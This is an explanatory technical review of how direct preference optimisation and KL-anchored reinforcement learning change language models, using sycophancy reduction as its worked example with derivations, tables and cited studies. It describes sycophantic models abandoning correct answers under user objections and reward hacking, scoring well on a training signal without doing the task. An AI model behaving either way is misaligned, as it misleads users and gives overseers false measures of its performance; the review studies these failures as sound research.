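# Side effects of direct preference optimisation and KL-anchored reinforcement learning on language models

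## Two ways to change what a language model does

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then change its behaviour in a stage called post-training. Two common post-training methods are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and KL-anchored reinforcement learning. In DPO, the developer supplies pairs of better and worse answers. In KL-anchored reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and a penalty discourages drift from the original model. Either method can produce the target behaviour, which is the specific change the developer wants. Either can also have side effects, which are all the other changes. For example, the model may lose knowledge, give less varied answers,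 find ways to score well without doing the task, or start to repeat itself.

Some language models abandon a correct answer as soon as a user disputes it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions and eleven objections, which range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." After the model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record whether the model switches to a wrong answer. One version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, switched 12% of the time. A developer would want to bring that figure close to zero without otherwise changing the model.

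The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. Here the examples would be dialogues in which the assistant politely keeps its correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts SFT, which works token by token on one right text, with preference methods, which work on whole responses and also show the model what to avoid. Both DPO and reinforcement learning usually start from a model already trained with SFT. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. They measure how much it changes against the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO or reinforcement learning begins.

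### A DPO run

The developer first needs preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the task above, the prompt would hold the question, the model's correct answer and the user's objection. The chosen response keeps the answer, and the rejected one apologises and changes it. In the procedure that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reference model writes both responses and people mark the better one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes pairs built from trivia questions and labelled to favour disagreeing with a mistaken user. It also describes a control, a second model trained on the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels. Any changes in that model come from the training itself, not from the preference.

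Training then goes through the pairs. For each response y the computer works out how much more or less probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, and this gives the implicit reward:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the policy's probability for the response, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and β (beta) is a coefficient that the developer sets. The loss for the pair is

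loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected one has fallen by 4, with β at 0.1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.4, the margin is 0.6 and the loss has dropped to 0.44. Each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows (0.5 at the start, 0.35 at a margin of 0.6). Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. Nothing in the loop requires the policy to write a response or a separate model to score one.

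DPO can teach a model a habit that isn't apparent in the preference pairs. In the post-training of OLMo-3-7B that Blank and colleagues studied, the DPO stage raised the rate of giving way from 12% to 32%, although they found no overt example of the habit in the data. About half of the pairs ranked a response by a large model, Qwen3-32B, above one by a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the large model was far more prone to give way. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The reversed labels nearly eliminated the habit, but few developers would want the resulting model because the training also pushed it towards the answers of a much weaker one.

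The model being trained can also generate the preference pairs. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to personal advice, where no answer key exists. The model lists people whom the user's conduct would affect and samples candidate responses. A frozen copy of the model then judges whether each of those people could accept each response, and acceptable responses become the chosen ones. Training used a variant of DPO with an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen response. Across four models, endorsement of users who stated an intention to cause harm fell by 89% on average. As a side effect, some trained models answered as if they were an affected person and described that person's hurt feelings as their own, probably because some of the candidate responses came from prompts to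 speak as that person. Another round of training, on pairs whose chosen response was in the assistant's voice, removed the problem.

### A reinforcement learning run

Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in which the policy generates its own responses to a batch of prompts and a reward function scores them. The frozen reference model computes probabilities for the same responses, and an optimiser adjusts the policy before the next batch.

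The score can come from a reward model, a second network that learns from preference pairs to assign a number to a response. The usual assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between the two responses' rewards. When people supply the preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human preferences are an awkward source of reward for the example task because people often like agreement, and a reward model can learn this preference and pass it on to the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism. The alternative is a verifiable reward, a rule that checks the response. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) gives the simplest form, which is 1 if the answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise.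 In the example task, a policy scores 1 if it still gives the right answer after the user objects.

The anchor enters as a subtraction. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues describe as standard, the optimiser works on

reward(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

If a response has a reward of 1, β is 0.1 and the policy makes that response three times as probable as the reference model does, the penalty is 0.11, which leaves a reward of 0.89. The average penalty over the policy's own responses equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO's loss is derived from the same objective, and under ideal conditions the two methods have the same optimum.

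Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy samples responses and the reward function scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward will follow from each point in a response. The advantage of a token is the difference between the reward obtained and that prediction. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping keeps the steps small. Once a token's new probability differs from its old one by more than a set fraction, often 20%, moving it further in the favoured direction does not improve the training objective. Training also updates the value model to improve its predictions. With a reward model and an anchor, PPO needs four networks at once, which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives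 as one of the reasons for DPO.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use PPO's value model. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, the reward function scores each, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four responses keep the correct answer and score 1 while the fourth abandons it and scores 0, the three have an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth of −1.73. The update then resembles PPO's, with the same clipping. If all four responses get the same score, the group produces no learning signal from the reward, however good or bad they are.

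In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used GRPO to train SmolLM3-3B on a true/false version of the example task, with 800 training questions and 64 responses per group. They measured how often an answer changed when the prompt included a user's opinion. One reward compared each answer's frequency in the group with the group's own forecasts, so it needed no answer key. With this reward, the rate fell from 23% to 4% and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. With a plain correctness reward, the rate fell to 5%. The paper describes the advantages and clipping used in the update but no other details, so these results are evidence about GRPO and cannot be attributed to a KL penalty.

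Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used an anchor and needed it to be fairly strong. Their reward combined resistance to pressure with attention to the evidence in the prompt. In early runs, the policy drifted into short, hedging answers, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400, and the differences in reward within a group nearly vanished. They added a minimum length and a preliminary SFT stage, and set the anchor's strength, β, to 0.2 because the policy collapsed at lower values.

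Readers cannot infer from a method's name where its data came from or what its KL penalty was anchored to. DPO often uses offline data, which is collected beforehand, and reinforcement learning often uses on-policy data, which the policy samples as it trains. But Bhaskar and colleagues drew their DPO pairs from the policy itself. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, collected reasoning traces by tree search and then ran a PPO-style update on that stored set. Their KL penalty measured distance from the old policy in the PPO update, which need not be a reference model frozen for the whole run.

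### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when they are equal, and it depends on the order in which one takes them. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all responses y of P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Imagine that the user objects and only two responses are possible. The reference model keeps its answer with probability 0.80 and gives way with probability 0.20. After training, the policy keeps its answer with probability 0.99 and gives way with probability 0.01. With the policy first, the divergence is

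0.99 · log(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.20) = 0.18

and with the reference model first it is

0.80 · log(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 · log(0.20/0.01) = 0.43

The version with the policy first is the reverse KL, and the one with the reference model first is the forward KL. The difference matters most at the extremes. If the policy stopped giving way altogether, the reverse KL would rise only to 0.22, but the forward KL would become infinite, because the policy would assign zero probability to something the reference model still does. When the policy adds new behaviour, the reverse KL can be the larger of the two. Suppose the policy gave a tenth of its probability to a nonsense response that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, and scaled down everything else in proportion. The reverse KL would be about 1.06 and the forward KL about 0.11.

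The penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL, which can be estimated from responses the policy has just written. It strongly penalises new behaviour but only weakly penalises the loss of things the original model used to do. Published measurements of drift use both directions. Beigi and colleagues plot reward against the reverse KL from the base model, while Mohsin and colleagues report the forward KL at only the first token of the response. They also found that the forward KL grew with the pressure in the prompt. Comparing two drift figures therefore requires knowing the KL direction, unit of text and set of prompts used for each.

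### The outcomes under comparison

The target-behaviour rate is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the developer wanted. This rate can mislead on its own. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed one part of their reward, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, but its accuracy of close to 50% on their balanced true/false questions revealed the problem.

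Stubbornness, or rejecting valid corrections, is a less obvious failure. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections after SFT on anti-sycophancy examples, 36% to 50% after GRPO, and 65% to 80% after training with the paper's own method. A good measure of the example task therefore counts errors in both directions, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also do for advice.

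Researchers measure general knowledge by testing the model before and after training. The most common test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects. Bhaskar and colleagues use a corrected version, MMLU-Redux, together with PopQA, which tests obscure facts. One test is not enough here either, because scores on different tests can move in opposite directions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then GRPO against a reward model, without a reasoning trace, its MMLU-Redux score rose from 70.0 to 71.7 while its PopQA score fell from 36.4 to 31.8.

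Output diversity is the variety among responses to the same prompt. Researchers measure it by sampling many responses and counting distinct phrases, or by computing how similar the responses are in meaning. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It shows as a gap between the training reward and an independent check, such as human judgement or a stricter test. Degenerate repetition is output that repeats words, sentences or actions without progress. Researchers measure it by counting recurring word sequences, or responses that loop until they reach the length limit.

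All of these can be tested on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution prompts. In-distribution prompts resemble the training prompts, for example new questions with the same objection, while out-of-distribution prompts differ in topic, form or task. Beigi and colleagues trained on one standard objection and tested with another wording. They also trained on one kind of sycophancy and tested on a different kind.

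### Comparing at equal installation

A model that has barely changed has few side effects, whichever method trained it. Blank and colleagues ran DPO on random subsets of their data and needed at least 75,000 pairs before the model gave way as often as the original DPO model did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports two groups of GRPO runs with different values in the reward, whose levels of sycophancy diverged over 1,000 steps. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a slow start to GRPO training with an explicit KL penalty and a reward for agreeing with users' errors. The original model tended to correct such errors, and the training loss was 0.00007 at step 25 and 0.016 at step 750. A test at step 25 would probably have found no lost knowledge, but that result would not show whether longer GRPO training causes such loss.

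Side effects should therefore be compared between models that have learned the target behaviour to the same degree. *How to train your model organism* (2026) partly does this for DPO and SFT. It planted biases in models that answer medical questions and compared only the candidates that had clearly acquired the bias. DPO scored higher than SFT on its measure of medical accuracy, by 0.134, 0.097 and 0.169 for the three biases. Requiring a clear bias excludes models that kept their knowledge because they did not learn the bias, but the methods may still be unequal, since one may pass the threshold narrowly and the other by a wide margin.

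Whether two models match also depends on the test. In experiments by Mytsyk and colleagues, GRPO ended at a rate of 4% and pinpoint tuning, a form of SFT that changes only selected parts of the network, at 3%. When the prompt also asked for a forecast of other people's answers, the rates were 7% and 19%. Only GRPO had used that prompt in training. Studies can disagree even more. For the OLMo 3 pipeline, Blank and colleagues attribute the rise in sycophancy to DPO and see no further rise in the later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), on one of its own measures, finds a rise of 2.2 points from DPO and 11.7 from that later stage.

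Even when two runs are well matched, the comparison depends on the settings the developer chose. Beta, the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of data all affect both the target behaviour and the side effects, so comparing a carefully tuned DPO run with a poorly tuned reinforcement learning run (or the reverse) mostly measures the difference in tuning. A better design trains each method at many settings and plots every resulting model, with the target-behaviour rate on one axis and a side effect on the other. Each method's frontier is the smallest side effect it produced at each rate of the target behaviour. If one frontier lies below the other throughout, that method does less damage on this measure. If they cross, the better method depends on how much of the behaviour the developer needs. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) uses such a frontier for forgetting.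 This design requires many training runs, and many comparisons use far fewer. Mytsyk and colleagues, for example, trained each configuration with a single random seed and tested it on 100 questions, so a one-point difference between two methods is a difference of one question.

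## How each method limits change from the original model

DPO and KL-anchored reinforcement learning share an objective but differ in which responses they use to limit change from the original model. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to whatever responses the policy generates during training. DPO limits change through the form of its loss rather than a separate penalty, and that loss is computed only on the responses in the preference pairs.

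### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, the ideal policy π is the one with the largest value of

J(π) = average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all possible responses. In the optimum, each of the reference model's probabilities is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore still has zero probability.

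Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Substituting this for the reward in J cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is largest at π*. The proof assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real network can only approximate such a policy.

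Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the second answer receives a reward, of 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the second probability by exp(2), or 7.39, and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing by Z, which is 2.92, gives an optimum of about 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.45 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms), and its J is 0.54. A policy that always gave the second answer would receive the full reward but incur a penalty of 0.60, for a J of 0.40. With β at 0.1, the multiplier would be about 22,000 and the optimum would give the second answer more than 99.9% of the time, so a weak penalty leaves little variety.

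Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the same formula from models of human choice, in which a decision-maker maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default. They point out that computing the optimum exactly requires listing every available action. For a language model, that means every possible response, so nobody can compute Z. Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by sampling responses and adjusting their probabilities, while DPO removes Z from the equations.

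### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give starts from the rearranged formula, which expresses a reward through the optimal policy and an unknown constant, β · log Z. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β · log( π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

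Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ of this difference, which now depends only on probabilities under two language models. The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy π that the developer is training and find the π that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which is the DPO loss given in the previous section.

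Dropping the constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every response's reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the two methods have identical optimal policies when human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

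That result concerns the whole distribution of preferences and assumes that the DPO policy's implicit reward is right for every response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this assumption unrealistic. Training on examples can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

### An answer outside the data

Suppose the developer in the three-answer example collects many comparisons between the first and second answers and none involving the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the second answer 73% of the time. The average DPO loss is then lowest when the margin between the two implicit rewards is also 1, which makes the second answer 0.6 × 7.39, or 4.43, times as probable as the first.

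The optimum has this ratio, but so do many other policies. One of them gives the three answers probabilities of 0.02, 0.089 and 0.891.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Average DPO loss | Average reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Optimum | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Same ratio, third answer dominant | 0.02 | 0.089 | 0.891 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.16 | −0.49 |

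The last two policies have the same DPO loss, although the last one mostly gives a worthless answer and is worse than the reference model on the original objective. The second answer has also become less probable than before training, an extreme case of likelihood displacement.

Reinforcement learning would not settle there. The policy would write the third answer 89% of the time, with a net score of −0.75 each time, because that answer receives no reward and is penalised for having become more probable. The other two answers would each have a net score of 1.61. Updates would therefore lower the probability of the third answer, without needing any comparison that includes it, as long as the reward function scored it correctly.

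The DPO loss permits the bad policy but does not necessarily lead to it. If each answer had its own adjustable parameter, training from the reference model would raise the second answer's parameter, lower the first's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. The answers' probabilities would then be about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so an update on two of them also moves the third. Song and colleagues show with a simple linear model that this can help, because when answers share features, training on two mediocre ones can lower the probability of both and raise that of a better one outside the data. The preference pairs do not constrain where the probability goes, which depends on how the network generalises.

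### How much of the response space the data must cover

Song and colleagues define the gap precisely in terms of coverage, or how large the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) can become. Global coverage means that a single finite number, C, limits this ratio for every response and every policy. In the three-answer example, C is 5 because a policy could put all its probability on the third answer, which has a reference probability of 0.2, and 1/0.2 is 5. C is far larger for real text. If each token in a fifty-token response has a one-in-two chance under the reference model, the whole response has a probability of about one in 10^15, so C must be at least about 10^15.

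The bound requires that true rewards are bounded, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average over that model's responses. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is then at most proportional to C times the square root of the average squared error. Without global coverage, there is no guarantee. The counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model writes only two. If β is 0.5 and the implicit rewards of those two are each too low by 0.05, their probabilities add up to 0.90, and the other 0.10 falls on the response that the reference model never writes. The reverse KL is then infinite, even though the implicit reward is almost right wherever there are data. A real language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so its KL would be very large but finite.

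The result for reinforcement learning requires only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It assumes that the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The best policy does at least as well on J as the reference model, which has no KL penalty and an average reward of at least −R. Since the best policy's own average reward is at most R, its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. If the reward model could give an unfamiliar response an unlimited score, reinforcement learning would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers usually prevent this by clipping or normalising the scores.

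The bound is loose in practice. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a change of 20 nats, which would make a response hundreds of millions of times more probable. It also assumes that training finds the best policy. The theory explains why a penalty on the policy's own responses is a more reliable restraint, but it cannot be used to predict how far a particular run will drift.

An experiment in the same paper tests the mechanism more directly. HyPO, the paper's hybrid method, keeps the DPO loss and the same preference pairs, but adds a reverse KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a KL divergence from the reference model of 44.9 after DPO and 27.1 after HyPO. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 69.0 and 49.0. Win rates as judged by GPT-4 were also higher with HyPO, at 46%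 compared with 42% for the smaller model and 51% compared with 44% for the larger. These figures are averages over three random seeds. Since the two methods differ only in the added penalty, the result is good evidence that an explicit penalty can reduce drift that DPO's built-in restraint allows. The experiment does not compare DPO with reinforcement learning.

### A stronger penalty than KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explicit KL penalty may be too weak when the reward comes from a fixed set of preferences. The argument covers both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on stored comparisons. Such a reward model is least reliable for responses that are rare in the data. Safe training would require a penalty that grows as quickly as the uncertainty about those responses.

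KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself (and then subtracts 1, up to a constant factor), so responses that are rare under the reference model raise it much more. The policy in the previous section moves a tenth of its probability to a nonsense response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. Its reverse KL is only about 1.06, but its average ratio is about 10,000. In the three-answer example, the average ratio is 2.0 for the optimum and 4.0 for the policy that mostly gives the third answer.

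Huang and colleagues build this divergence into DPO by replacing the logarithm in its loss with another function, a one-line code change. Their method, χPO, can need less data. Earlier theory on simple linear policies found that DPO and PPO need more data when the data poorly cover even one policy that training could produce. With χPO, the amount needed depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer wants to match. A developer with narrow data can therefore count on a result close to the best policy that the data cover well.

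The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards, and pairs sampled from the reference model. The paper also proves that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. It shows that adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, a common remedy for drift, does not provide the guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex (any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set). Neural networks do not satisfy that condition. A combined loss may still work well in a particular run, but these theorems do not guarantee it.

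### Labels that always favour one response

In the three-answer example, people disagreed, with 73% preferring the second answer. But preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair, which makes every preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO then no longer limits change from the original model, even on the responses in the data.

If people always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β. The DPO loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, but no finite margin brings it to zero. With β at 0.5, a margin of 5 makes the second answer about 13,000 times as probable as the first. A larger β reduces the change in probability for a given margin, but the loss still falls as the margin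 grows.

The same problem arises when the true preference is uncertain but labels are few. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent raters will unanimously choose it about half the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is less exposed, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because developers regularise the reward model, so it does not fit such labels perfectly. It assigns a finite difference in reward, so the KL penalty still has an effect. The advantage comes from this imperfect fit, because the objective has the same infinite solution for both methods.

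Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response, without first converting that probability into an unbounded reward. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. For a pair with a certain label, the loss is lowest when training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one by 1/(2β), and it rises again if the log-ratio increases further. With β at 0.5 the target is 1, so the second answer in the example ends up 1.63 times as probable as the first. The proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data, the reference model and the policy all give positive probability to the same responses. Song and colleagues construct a similar failure for IPO when coverage is incomplete, so it does not solve the problem of the third answer.

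β still matters in practice because real training runs stop before the margin becomes infinite. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7B models with DPO on 64,000 preference pairs and tested the checkpoint from each run with the lowest loss on held-out data. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a strong fixed model.

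| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of β were well below the 0.1 that the developers of both model families had used. But for Tulu 2, halving β from the best setting brought the score below that of the original model, and halving it again ruined the output. In the Mistral models, smaller values of β also led to very large changes in probability for more tokens. A developer can use β to control drift in DPO, but the safe range differs between models, and quality drops sharply below it.

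### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Another 2026 result appears to contradict the equivalence of DPO and reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, consider pairs for which the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. From the formula for the optimum,

log( π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) ) = log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) + ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / β

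If the first term on the right is negative enough, the sum is negative too, and the optimal policy still makes the rejected response more probable. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one, which gives a first term of −3. With a reward difference of 1 and β at 0.5, the second term is 2. The sum is −1, so the optimal policy makes the rejected response 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

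Yang and colleagues argue that the derivation of DPO implicitly assumes that this never happens, and that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when it does. The algebra above does not need that assumption because it uses only the difference in reward, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the equivalence under the Bradley–Terry model without any condition on the reference model. With enough comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO would reach the same 2.7 to 1 ratio as reinforcement learning. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared optimum agrees with human preferences.

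The paper's practical warning still holds. DPO's loss measures improvement relative to the reference model, so it can fall a long way while the policy still prefers the rejected response. Yang and colleagues add that the policy can get stuck in this state because the updates weaken. In the example, the weight on each update falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 when the two responses become equally probable, so training slows but does not stop.

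Liu and colleagues compared how often the implicit reward and the policy each ranked the better response first. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward did so in 72% of held-out pairs for Mistral and 77% for Tulu 2, but the policies gave the better response a higher probability in only 50% and 46% of pairs. With β at 0.01, the figure for the policies rose to 61% in both models. A developer who monitors only implicit rewards may therefore conclude that training has reversed a preference when it has only weakened it. A response's total probability also depends on its length, so a policy's ranking accuracy does not directly measure how often it will write good answers.

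Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, constrained preference optimisation, which adds a constraint to the RLHF objective so that its optimum favours the chosen response. Meeting the constraint can require more drift from the reference model, because the original optimum was the best trade-off between reward and drift at the given β.

### The explicit penalty in code

The theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the training program pushes the policy towards a lower KL divergence, but whether it does depends on where the developer puts the penalty.

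In the older method, the training program subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward, and the usual update treats the result as an ordinary reward. The published pseudocode for GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates that estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this often gives the wrong update. It identifies the problem in descriptions of GRPO and in widely used training software, including TRL and Open Instruct.

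The error arises because KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Changing the policy alters the log-ratio for each response and also how often each response occurs. Differentiating an estimate captures the first effect and misses the second. For responses sampled from the current policy, the consequences depend on the estimate:

| Estimate for one response | What it estimates | Average gradient when differentiated |
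|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | reverse KL, without bias | zero |
| log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | reverse KL, without bias and usually with less noise | that of the forward KL |
| ½ · ( log(π/π_ref) )² | reverse KL, with some bias | that of the reverse KL |

The gradient of the plain log-ratio averages to zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase in one response's probability is offset by decreases elsewhere. The program can therefore log a correct KL value while the penalty adds only noise to the updates. The squared estimate has the correct gradient, even though it is the least accurate of the three estimates with large samples.

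The estimate in the second row is common in practice and restrains the policy, but it leads to a different optimum from the intended one. Tang and Munos give this optimum as β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example with β at 0.5, it is 0.21, 0.71 and 0.08, close to the intended 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. The difference is much larger with β at 0.1, where the first answer has a probability of 4.8% instead of the intended less than 0.01%.

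This version of the penalty protects existing answers better but is weaker against new ones. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 1 to a nonsense response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, and 0 to everything else. With β at 0.1, the intended penalty limits that response to about 2% of the policy's output at the optimum, while the forward KL allows about 90%. Training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples, so a real run might never find one this rare. Still, two runs with the same β can have quite different protection against reward errors, depending on which penalty they use.

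Many programs compute a KL penalty for each token and add up the gradients, which ignores the effect of an early token on later ones. If an unusual first word leads to an unusual paragraph, the penalty on that word should reflect the whole paragraph, but this method counts only the word itself. A correct calculation multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

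In small simulations, differentiating the plain log-ratio moved the policy away from its target, and using the second estimate moved it toward the target more slowly than a correct gradient did. For language models, Tang and Munos found that the correct gradient made a significant difference when the KL divergence was large, as in distillation, where a model learns from its own responses to match another model's probabilities. An incorrect penalty may therefore do little harm in a short run that stays close to the reference model, but matter more in a longer run. In a comparison of side effects, a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing where the penalty is applied and what form it takes.

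### A collapse with the penalty in the loss

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, link a failed experiment to this problem. They used GRPO to train three models to write free-text answers to medical exam questions. The reward combined a language model's judgement, the overlap between medical concepts in the response and the correct answer, and a small penalty for padding and repetition. The loss included a KL penalty weighted by β. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B completed training and improved. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration, across three learning rates and β values of 0.01 and 0.05.

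Tanna and Jindal explain the collapse by citing Tang and Munos to argue that a KL penalty in the loss has zero expected gradient under the off-policy updates that occur when training on a single GPU with a batch size of one. However, Tang and Munos's zero-gradient result is for the plain log-ratio with samples from the current policy, and Tanna and Jindal do not specify which estimate they used. The smaller models also had the penalty in the loss but did not collapse. Tanna and Jindal describe the settings as identical across models, but the smaller models trained at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the 7B runs used lower rates.

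Even if the penalty had no effect, that alone would not explain the collapse, because other GRPO runs remain stable without any penalty. Lambert shows one such run for OLMo-2-7B, with β set to zero, in which the reward rose over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Separating the possible causes would require runs of the same Qwen model with no KL term, and others with the penalty in the reward. Tanna and Jindal report neither. Their result shows that adding a KL term to the loss does not guarantee stable training, but the cause of this collapse remains unknown.

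### Which recipes still use a KL penalty

The first application of RLHF to language models, in 2019, adjusted the strength of the penalty, β, during training. The developers chose a target KL divergence, and a controller raised β when the policy had drifted beyond the target and lowered it when it had drifted less, by at most 2% each time. The controller made runs with different random seeds end at similar distances from the reference model, which is useful for comparing side effects. According to Lambert, most later recipes either fix β at a small value or omit the penalty.

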